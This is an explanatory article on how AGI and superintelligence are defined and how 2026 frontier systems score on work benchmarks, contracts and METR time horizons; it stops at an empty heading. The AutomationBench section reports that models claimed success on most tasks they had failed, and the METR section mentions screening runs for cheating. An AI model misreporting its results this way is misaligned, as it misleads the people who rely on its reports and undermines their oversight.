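# Definitions of AGI and superintelligence, and whether the AI systems of 2026 meet them

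## What a definition of AGI has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with abilities about as broad and as strong as a human's. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Researchers, companies and forecasters roughly agree on these descriptions, but they disagree about how broad and how strong an AGI's abilities must be. The same system, with the same test results, can therefore count as AGI under one definition and fall well short under another.

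### Where the term comes from

Mark Gubrud first used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and could do nearly any job that would otherwise need a human mind. In 2001 Shane Legg, who did not know of Gubrud's paper, coined the term again for a book that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published in 2007 as *Artificial General Intelligence*. This history comes from *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote.

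Of the two early definitions, only Gubrud's compares the machine with humans, using the human brain as the measure. Goertzel and Pennachin's requires some self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve varied and complex problems, and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown to the system when its makers built it.

The term AGI once belonged to a small community who held on to the idea of thinking machines through the "AI winter" of the 1990s, a low point for the field. Goertzel recalls that people took you for a nutcase if you mentioned the subject. Then business leaders adopted the term and its meaning slipped, as Musser recounts in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say AGI mean superintelligence or consciousness. He separates generality from level of ability. A pocket calculator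 is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems that learn to predict the next word of a text) were barely articulate, yet a user could ask them for almost anything. He considers those models to have been AGI already. Years after those models appeared, in September 2026, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally believes his company has reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

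### The choices behind a verdict

In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) compare how three companies describe AGI. OpenAI's AGI would "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google's would be at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Microsoft describes a common view on which an AI matches human performance at all tasks. In each description, "human" is ambiguous, because it could mean the best person at each task, a random person, or some average over everybody. A system that translates a contract better than a random adult has probably beaten someone who doesn't speak the second language, which is easier than beating a professional translator.

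To define the reference group precisely, testers need a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people from the chosen group on the same tasks under the same conditions. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, on the grounds that real-world work draws on knowledge from schooling and adult life. Testers also have to specify what the baseline measures. On its page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that the model beat the foundation's human baseline on 96% of the levels of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar environments that the player has to figure out. That baseline measures how efficiently people use their actions. The same model and people could rank differently if the baseline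 measured minutes or dollars.

A definition of AGI also has to settle which tasks count. "Economically valuable work" includes plumbing and surgery unless the definition explicitly excludes them, while "cognitive tasks" appears to leave them out. But the list of cognitive abilities in Burnell and colleagues' framework includes motor control, whether of a body or of robotic actuators. Fletcher and Khan object that benchmarks favour clearly specified tasks, such as exam questions and coding problems, whereas human intelligence is most evident when goals conflict and information is partial. It is easier to score a tax form with every figure supplied than work for a client who wants two incompatible things, and few benchmarks include such a client.

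It matters whether a definition requires a system to pass most tasks or all of them, because AI systems have a jagged profile, meaning superhuman strengths beside weaknesses below the human average. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. In a round-up from the same weeks, he credited Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge with a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about the prime numbers, and also described AIs as "remarkably bad" at writing. These are one writer's impressions, but they illustrate how a system's strengths could let it meet a definition that requires most tasks, while a single weakness would make it fail one that requires all of them.

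Requiring "all" abilities also sets a standard that most people would fail. If ten abilities were independent, only one person in 1,024 (two to the tenth power) would score above the median on every one. Human abilities do correlate, so the true share is higher, but a system that beats the median adult at everything is still doing something most adults cannot. A definition that uses "most" needs a unit. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, uses jobs weighted by money to define what he prefers to call transformative AI. An AI agent passes his "Economic Turing Test" for a job if an employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI and it does the work. The threshold is half of all jobs, weighted by money, so a surgeon's job counts for more than a cashier's.

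A system may also pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Burnell and colleagues warn that repeated runs of the same task can produce wildly different results, especially when the task has several steps. Suppose a job has ten steps, errors occur independently at each step, and nobody catches them. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete the whole job correctly about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). At 99% per step, it will do so about 90% of the time. Whether the system "can do" the job therefore depends on the success rate the definition requires, and many definitions don't give one.

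Tools and time change what a test measures. A history quiz tests a system's memory if it has no internet connection and its search ability if it has one, so Burnell and colleagues want human participants to have the same tools as the machine. They also want response speed reported, since an assistant that fixes a software bug in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours.

A definition of AGI also has to settle whether it applies to a model or to a whole system. The model is the trained network alone. The system also includes a harness, the software that feeds the model its inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Burnell and colleagues would judge the whole system, because developers often keep the components secret and because a bare model behaves differently from the product people use. They acknowledge a drawback, which is that the same model becomes more or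 less intelligent depending on its harness, much as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. A 2026 product may also use more than one model. According to the newsletter Last Week in AI (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 passes cybersecurity requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Anyone who tests the product on those subjects is at least partly testing an older model.

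The criteria so far concern what a system can do, but François Chollet, an AI researcher, holds that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His objection to ordinary benchmarks, as Fletcher and Khan summarise it, is that developers can "buy" a high score with enough data and narrow optimisation. A person who plays passable chess after an afternoon performs as well as a program that needed a million games to reach the same standard, but the person learned far more efficiently. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a human and still learn and reason better. By that standard, a model trained on much of the internet falls short however well it scores on tests.

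A held-out test partly answers this objection. Its items are private, so the system cannot have seen them in training and memorised the answers. But a developer can still train a model on thousands of similar problems, so a high score doesn't show how much practice the model needed to acquire the skill.

Finally, a definition has to settle who certifies that a system meets it. The companies that build these systems also define AGI, run many of the published tests and sell the product. Burnell and colleagues ask for an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the scores. The question already has financial consequences. Under the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI, independent experts must verify a declaration of AGI, and leaked documents tied such a declaration to $100 billion in profits. Fletcher and Khan suspect that a clause of this kind may reward delay and vagueness,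 because the label changes what each partner stands to gain even when the technology stays the same.

### One system, two verdicts

A hypothetical example illustrates the effect of these choices. A system named Lark takes a benchmark of 100 tasks, of which 80 are tasks a person would do at a computer and 20 are physical. Testers judge Lark as a whole system, with web search, and allow one working day per task. Lark fails all 20 physical tasks.

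The lenient setting compares Lark with the median adult and includes only computer tasks. Lark passes a task if it succeeds in at least half of its attempts, and it counts as AGI if it passes more than half of the tasks. The strict setting compares Lark with the median professional in the relevant field and includes all 100 tasks. Lark must succeed in nine attempts out of ten to pass a task, and it must pass every task to count as AGI.

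| Setting | Tasks passed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 76 of 80 | AGI |
| Lenient, but nine successes in ten attempts | 52 of 80 | AGI |
| Lenient, but against professionals | 44 of 80 | AGI |
| Lenient, but physical tasks count | 76 of 100 | AGI |
| Lenient, but against professionals and physical tasks count | 44 of 100 | Not AGI |
| Lenient, but every task required | 76 of 80 | Not AGI |
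| Strict | 30 of 100 | Not AGI |

If the definition required "all" tasks instead of "most", Lark would fail it because of four tasks. Lark would still meet the definition with either a tougher reference group or the inclusion of physical work, but not with both. Two people could therefore each accept the other's change as harmless and still reach opposite answers. The table doesn't show how much training data Lark needed to get this good, because it records only performance and nothing about learning.

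### The frontier systems of 2026

A frontier system is one of the most capable AI systems at a given date, and in 2026 that date needs stating. Scores belong to versions. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional work, OpenAI puts GPT-6.2 Astra 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost, as reported by Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. Those two releases are eleven weeks apart. The main lines are these:

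- GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI, came out on 3 September 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, the date Rojas gives, together with GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the one for everyday work. In early December thezvi, in *AI #197*, still named GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model, though he was mostly using Claude Opus 5.5 himself.
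- Claude Fable, from Anthropic, began with Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the date of Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5.1 came next, and then Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable carries strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.
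- Claude Opus is Anthropic's cheaper line. Opus 5.5 arrived in September 2026, and Last Week in AI describes it as a match for Fable 5.1 on most work.
- Gemini 4, from Google, has four versions. Argon came first, about two weeks before the end-of-October launch of Carbon, according to Mediafax's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon*. Google announced Carbon on 28 October, in a post by Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, and opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November, as Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, confirms. Carbon is the more advanced of the two, but Google still recommends Argon for most ordinary tasks, Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world* notes. Hydrogen followed on 12 November and Neon on 18 November, by the dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

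## The OpenAI Charter's test of economically valuable work

OpenAI's Charter, a statement of its principles published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". One of the Charter's promises depends on that definition. If another project that shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. Applying the promise requires knowing what counts as AGI, but the Charter contains no test for it and no method for adding up different kinds of work.

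### The wording, part by part

"Highly autonomous" excludes a system that does well only under close human supervision. If a lawyer has to rewrite a contract that a program drafted, the program has helped with the lawyer's work but hasn't done it. "Highly" leaves room for some supervision, as it should, because employees are supervised too. A junior accountant receives a brief, asks questions about it and hands the result to a manager. A sensible reading would allow an AI system about as much help as a person in the same job gets.

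The plural "systems" also matters. Taken literally, it means no single model has to be good at everything, because one system could write the software while another runs the payroll.

"Outperform" is stricter than "match", so a system that tied with professionals on every task would not meet the definition. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the system has to be better in quality, speed or cost. Suppose a program writes a market report in ten minutes for five dollars, which is much faster and cheaper than a consultant, but the report is slightly worse. Plenty of clients would accept that trade for a market report, but few would accept it for a bridge design.

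"Economically valuable work" includes physical jobs as well as desk jobs, and it ties the definition to changing prices. If an AI system learns to translate as well as any professional and costs almost nothing to run, the price of translation collapses, and translation becomes a smaller share of what the economy pays for. If work is measured at each year's prices, AI systems could therefore take over one occupation after another and never reach half of the total value. Fixing prices at some date, such as 2018, avoids this problem, but then occupations that appear later don't count.

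### Counting "most" by tasks, hours and wages

"Most" presumably means more than half, but it is unclear what should be counted. In a town with four kinds of work, for example, an AI system might outperform workers at customer emails and financial analyses, while people remain better at home care and negotiating contracts.

| Work | Tasks | Hours per task | Total hours | Hourly wage | Total wages | Who does it better? |
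|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer emails | 5,000 | 0.1 | 500 | $20 | $10,000 | AI system |
| Financial analyses | 350 | 10 | 3,500 | $80 | $280,000 | AI system |
| Home-care visits | 2,500 | 2 | 5,000 | $20 | $100,000 | People |
| Contract negotiations | 250 | 4 | 1,000 | $80 | $80,000 | People |

The system outperforms people at 5,350 of 8,100 tasks (66%), which account for 4,000 of 10,000 hours of work (40%) and $290,000 of $470,000 in wages (62%). It is therefore AGI if work is measured by tasks or wages, but not if it is measured by hours.

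The task count depends heavily on emails that take six minutes each. If the system lost its lead in financial analysis, it would still outperform people at 62% of the tasks, but those tasks would account for only 2% of the wages. Home care, by contrast, fills half of the town's working hours but earns only 21% of its pay. Somebody who reads the definition as covering only computer work would exclude home care, and the system would then pass by all three measures, with 96% of tasks, 80% of hours and 78% of wages.

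Weighting work by wages seems closest to the Charter's phrase "economically valuable", and Ben Mann's Economic Turing Test also weights jobs by money. Weighting by hours better shows how much of people's working time a machine could take over. Counting tasks is the weakest method, because nobody can say where one task ends and the next begins. Fifty emails, for example, could count as fifty tasks or as one. Most benchmarks still report a share of tasks.

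### Four tests of digital work

No benchmark samples the whole economy. The four closest to OpenAI's wording all leave out physical work, so a perfect score on any of them would not show whether a system could do the home-care visits in the example.

OpenAI's own test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covers 44 mainly digital occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. These occupations have the largest total pay among mainly digital ones in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience created 1,320 tasks from their own past work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a slide deck, a spreadsheet or a legal memo. The average task takes an expert seven hours.

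To score a model, other experts from the same occupation read the request and rank two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a person and one by the model. A single comparison takes over an hour. On a subset of 220 tasks, the experts rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models in the study, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of cases.

That figure counts ties as well as wins, so Claude was further from parity than it suggests. Two equally good professionals would each score above 50%, or 55% if they tied a tenth of the time. Claude lost 52.4% of its comparisons, so people won more often than it did. Later scores are much higher but poorly documented. AI Newspaper Today's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Scores 83% on Economic Value Test* reports one, and *LLM Benchmark Watch* gives GPT-5.5 84.9%. Both are secondary pages, and the second gets the model's release date wrong,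 so these scores need confirmation. OpenAI published no GDPval score in its launch tables for GPT-6 Astra. If 84.9% is right and ties were not extremely common, GPT-5.5 outperformed professionals on these tasks.

The weak point is autonomy. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that each request supplies the full context, whereas people at work often have to find out what the task is. Performance fell when they reduced the context. The model also gets only one attempt at each task, and no task requires it to talk to anyone or use proprietary software. Their estimates of the time and money a model could save also assume that an expert reviews the output and redoes it if it isn't good enough.

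The Remote Labor Index requires much more of the agent. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought finished projects from freelancers, mostly on Upwork, and kept 240 of them. The projects include product designs, architectural plans, animated videos, games and data analyses. The freelancers took a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours per project, and the median price was $200. An AI agent receives each project's brief and input files. Three evaluators compare its result with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

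The best agent of October 2025, Manus, reached 2.5%. In the roughly 400 evaluations that the researchers analysed, 46% of deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% contained corrupted files. One agent produced an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes.

Mazeika and colleagues also added up the prices of the projects that each agent completed. Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5 (2.1% against 1.7%), but GPT-5's were worth more in total ($1,180 against $858, out of a possible $143,991). As in the town example, which agent ranks higher depends on whether one counts projects or dollars.

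By mid-2026 the rates had risen steeply. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the rate is 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5. Some of the rise may come from a better set-up, because each agent now gets up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticises its work until it improves. The Charter's definition allows this help, since no person provides it. None of these runs includes GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 or a later Claude model, so the current rate could well be higher.

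The other two tests replace human judges with programs. For *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) worked with more than 250 experts to turn projects that had taken the experts days or weeks into 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, from finance to brain imaging. A program compares the agent's output with the expert's reference, which the agent never sees. Many tasks have a precondition that the output must meet to score above zero. For example, if an agent plans a path for a cutting machine and the tool would collide with something, it scores zero, however accurate the rest of the path is.

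In June 2026 the best combination of model and harness, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, fully passed 24.0% of the tasks and none in the hardest group. The harness made a large difference. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 13.2% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 20.4% in Cursor, a rival coding tool. Sun and colleagues sorted the failures of one Claude set-up and found that about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. They attribute these failures to a lack of specialist knowledge.

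Scores are higher on a revised version with 122 public tasks. In late November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* with 45.9% full passes, or 56 tasks. Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 had 43.4% each, and GPT-6 Astra had 42.6%. OpenAI reports 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra without specifying whether that means full passes or an average that includes partial credit. The figure matches neither the model's full-pass rate on the leaderboard nor its average with partial credit there, which is 73.1%. OpenAI later reported a score 5.2 points higher for GPT-6.2 Astra, which would be about 64.5% if the company kept the same measure. OpenAI's figure suggests that an AI system can pass most of these tasks, but the leading system on the leaderboard passes slightly less than half.

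*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) covers routine office work that runs across several applications. Shepard and Salimans, who both work at the automation company Zapier, built simulated versions of 47 applications, such as email, calendars and customer databases. In one task, two meetings clash, and the agent has to find the company's priority policy in a spreadsheet, mark the less important meeting as rescheduled, and post a summary that includes both meetings' identification numbers. A program then checks the final state of every application, with no partial credit. An agent that emails the whole company as a precaution fails.

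In April 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 9.9% of the tasks. By September, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra completed 41.4%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 31.4%. These results don't include a completion rate for office workers. To check that the tasks were solvable, Shepard and Salimans gave models hints about where to look, and even small models then completed around 80–100%.

Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same score, but they passed different tasks, and 70% of Gemini's passes were tasks that Opus failed. Between them, the two models passed about 16.6% of the tasks, against 9.9% for the better one alone, though some of the difference may be luck because each score comes from a single run. The Charter's plural "systems" could therefore raise a score considerably, provided that somebody knows which system to give which job. The Charter also requires the systems to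 be highly autonomous, but in 72% of Opus's failures and 91% of Gemini's, the model reported that it had succeeded. An employer would have to check all of the model's work to find the failures, and that checking is itself economically valuable work.

| Test | What counts as success | Earliest result given | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Experts prefer the AI's product or call it a tie | 47.6%, Claude Opus 4.1 | 84.9%, GPT-5.5 (unconfirmed) |
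| Remote Labor Index | A reasonable client would accept the project | 2.5%, Manus | 15.8%, Claude Fable 5 |
| Agents' Last Exam | The output passes every programmed check | 24.0%, GPT-5.5 | 45.9%, Gemini 4 Carbon (revised task set) |
| AutomationBench | Every application ends in the right state | 9.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.4%, GPT-6 Astra |

### Why the scores are so far apart

GPT-5.5 has scores on three of these tests: 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index, 24.0% on Agents' Last Exam and, if the secondary report is right, 84.9% on GDPval. Because the model is the same, most of the gap must come from differences between the tests.

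One difference is the kind of work. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as ones that many professions share, such as writing, web research and administration. Their own projects more often involve design, video, audio and three-dimensional models, where an agent has to look at or listen to its output and notice mistakes. Agents succeeded at some of this work, including sound effects, logos and interactive charts, but struggled when they had to operate complex software to check the result. For a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its three-dimensional model was malformed and had no textures.

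The length of the projects seems a less likely explanation, even though the index's average project takes a professional four times as long as GDPval's. The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken people and found that the agents' success rate did not fall as the projects got longer. The agents failed to transcribe a piece of music, which is quick work for a skilled person, but finished in minutes some coding jobs that would take a person hours. This finding is a problem for the time horizon, which rates AI systems by the length of task they can finish.

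Scores also depend heavily on what counts as a pass. A GDPval grader chooses between two products, so a model can win with a flawed report if the professional's is worse or just less attractive. The winning work may still be unusable, for example if a client needs twelve working files and only eleven work. For the same runs of Agents' Last Exam, Snorkel AI reports that GPT-6 Astra earns 73.1% with partial credit and 42.6% when only complete successes count.

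Disagreement among graders also pushes GDPval scores towards 50%. Patwardhan and colleagues found that two human experts agreed on 71% of comparisons. Suppose there are no ties and each grader independently picks the worse product 18% of the time, which would produce about that level of agreement. A model whose work is really better on only 10% of tasks would then win about 24% of its comparisons (0.10 × 0.82 + 0.90 × 0.18). The same errors would lower a very strong model's score. This calculation is simplified, and some disagreement reflects taste instead of error, but it shows that a preference score can greatly overstate a weak model's ability.

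Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliability because nearly every project failed. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. A better reason to trust the low scores is that Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every deliverable that evaluators had marked as a success. An AI judge was a poor replacement for the evaluators. The Center for AI Safety tuned it on older models and then tested it on newer ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human evaluators, though it still ranked the models in roughly the right order.

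The designers' choice of difficulty affects scores at least as much. Shepard and Salimans made tasks harder when models solved them too easily, by adding irrelevant records, misleading names and rules that override other rules. They also wrote a set of simple office tasks without these obstacles, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that scored 1.5% on the main benchmark, completed 97% of them. Both sets consist of office work, but neither percentage is the share of office work that the model can do, because nobody knows how often real office work resembles either set. This is the main reason not to compare any of these scores directly with the Charter's threshold of "most" economically valuable work.

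The tests also support different conclusions about replacing workers. When an agent completes a project on the Remote Labor Index, the client could have done without the freelancer. When a model wins a GDPval comparison, somebody still had to write the request, collect the files and check the result, so the model has saved a professional some hours but has not necessarily replaced them. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both tests to go along with real usefulness, but argue that the tasks are too well-defined and self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over whole digital professions. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring, project management and other work that involves clients or a team, and Mazeika and colleagues accept that an agent with a perfect score might still fall short of people at such work.

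Low scores can also understate an AI system's economic value. A firm can reorganise its work around what the system does well, as factories changed their layout for electric motors, and no benchmark of existing projects would measure the effect. Mazeika and colleagues note that the electronic calculator replaced people who did sums for a living but couldn't do their next jobs. They expect that an AI able to do all of today's remote work, without narrow training for the test, would have skills general enough to learn new jobs as they appear.

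### Evidence from firms

If AI systems already outperformed people at most paid work, firms should be using them widely and producing more with fewer people. The share of US firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026.

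That number doesn't measure how much human work AI has replaced, because a firm that uses AI to tidy up its emails counts as much as one that has replaced its call centre. Low adoption also doesn't prove that the systems are incapable. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because laws, habits and procedures had to change first, and they built GDPval partly to avoid relying on such slow indicators. The survey does show that most American firms had not adopted AI by the summer of 2026.

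Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied software, where AI is unusually strong. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

A likely explanation is that writing code was never the only bottleneck. Somebody still has to decide what to build, review the code, test it and persuade people to use it, and writing code faster doesn't speed up those steps. Some of the extra code may also be worth little. For the Charter, the result therefore depends on what counts as "work". AI has multiplied the amount of code written but has had a much smaller effect on the production of software that people want, which is closer to "economically valuable" work. The study is only indirect evidence on whether AI can replace developers. It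 suggests that developers produce more code with AI, but it doesn't show whether a firm could keep its releases steady with fewer developers. Answering that would require employment and output data from the same firms.

### The definition as a contract term

For several years, whether OpenAI had reached AGI was also a legal matter. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, and OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Under a clause in their agreement, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the clause through OpenAI's public statements and notes that a contract needs a more concrete definition than the Charter's. With billions of dollars at stake, lawyers could have disputed the meaning of "outperform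 humans at most economically valuable work".

The companies seem to have agreed on a sum of money instead. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported, based on documents OpenAI had distributed to investors, that a 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. Willison quotes the report from a TechCrunch summary. The figure is credible but unconfirmed, because neither company had published the agreement and the figure rests on one outlet's account of leaked documents.

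A profit threshold is easier to check than the Charter's wording, but it doesn't measure whether a system outperforms people. OpenAI could earn $100 billion from a moderately useful system if a billion people paid for it. It could also earn very little from a system that outperforms people at nearly every job if competitors sold an equally good one at cost. Even the profit test left room for argument, because it depended on what the systems could earn rather than what they had earned.

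In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The passages Willison quotes describe this procedure but don't give the standard the experts were to apply. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process had not changed.

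The arrangement lasted about six months. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement, which gives Microsoft a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded from that phrase that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports its removal as fact. They are very probably right, because the announcement doesn't mention AGI and the terms that used to depend on it now have calendar dates. The announcement leaves open what happened to the rights over research methods, which the October agreement had tied to the panel's verdict.

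One day earlier, OpenAI's chief executive had published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which repeats the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity but leaves out the Charter's definition of AGI. In September 2026, Greg Brockman said he personally thinks OpenAI has reached AGI. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) notes that he gave no definition or threshold. None of the payments or licences in the April announcement depended on whether he was right.

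## Anthropic's "powerful AI" and the length of task AI can finish

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes about "powerful AI" instead of AGI to avoid the older term's "sci-fi baggage and hype", as Arena Magazine quotes him. He defined powerful AI in October 2024, in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeated the definition in January 2026 to describe the level of AI that raises civilisational concerns for him. It lists six properties:

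- The system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
- It has all the interfaces of a person who works remotely, such as text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and internet access, and uses them more skilfully than the most capable humans.
- It can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and finish it alone, asking questions where a good employee would.
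- It has no body but can control tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work separately or collaborate as people do.

Amodei compares the system with the best people in each field, a much stronger group than the Charter's. He is more lenient about physical work, which counts only if a computer can direct it. A system needs all six properties to qualify.

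### Expert ability and the tools of a remote worker

A Nobel Prize rewards a discovery, so there is no obvious human baseline for the first property. The strongest evidence is in mathematics, where Claude has contributed to recent proofs, in line with Amodei's example of unsolved theorems. Zvi describes these proofs in *AI #196* as coming "fast and furious".

AI systems are weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. It also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays both results from MIT Technology Review. Both tasks resemble routine academic work, such as writing exams and marking essays. The systems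 of 2026 therefore seem to meet Amodei's standard in some fields, but it is hard to defend the claim that they meet it in "most relevant fields".

The paid-work benchmarks are the closest evidence for the second property. GPT-6 Astra fully completed only about two fifths of the tasks on AutomationBench and Agents' Last Exam. Scores are higher with partial credit, but full passes fit Amodei's definition better, because an assistant who fills in every field of a flight booking but doesn't pay has not booked the flight. On these results, no system uses a remote worker's tools better than the most capable humans.

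### How METR measures the length of a task

The third property, long autonomous tasks, has the most data. Amodei's January essay cites METR's time horizon as evidence of progress towards powerful AI. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), defines the 50% horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

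METR starts with a suite of 228 tasks of many lengths, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity (METR, 2026). Each task has clear instructions and a result that a program can score. Each must also be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, whereas debugging a complex system can be a long task because each fix reveals new problems.

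METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks, METR has no reliable timings and uses estimates.

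Next, each model attempts every task six times, and reviewers look for runs that earned their score by cheating. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of human time. The curve can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which P reaches 0.8.

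Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Naam gives the model's 80% horizon as 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, these two values imply that k is 1. On the same curve, the 90% horizon is about 1.8 hours and the 99% horizon is about ten minutes. The 99% figure is only an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

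The calculation partly supports an objection from the AI critic Gary Marcus, who argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the main problem with these systems is reliability. An employer would not keep someone who got half of their two-day jobs wrong. But if a program can check the result, a failure does little harm, because the employer can run the model again.

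On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts help only with the mixed third. A 50% horizon therefore depends on both which tasks a model can do at all and how consistently it does them.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long an agent can work unsupervised. When agents complete a task, they typically do so several times faster than people.

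### Ngo's AGI indexed by time

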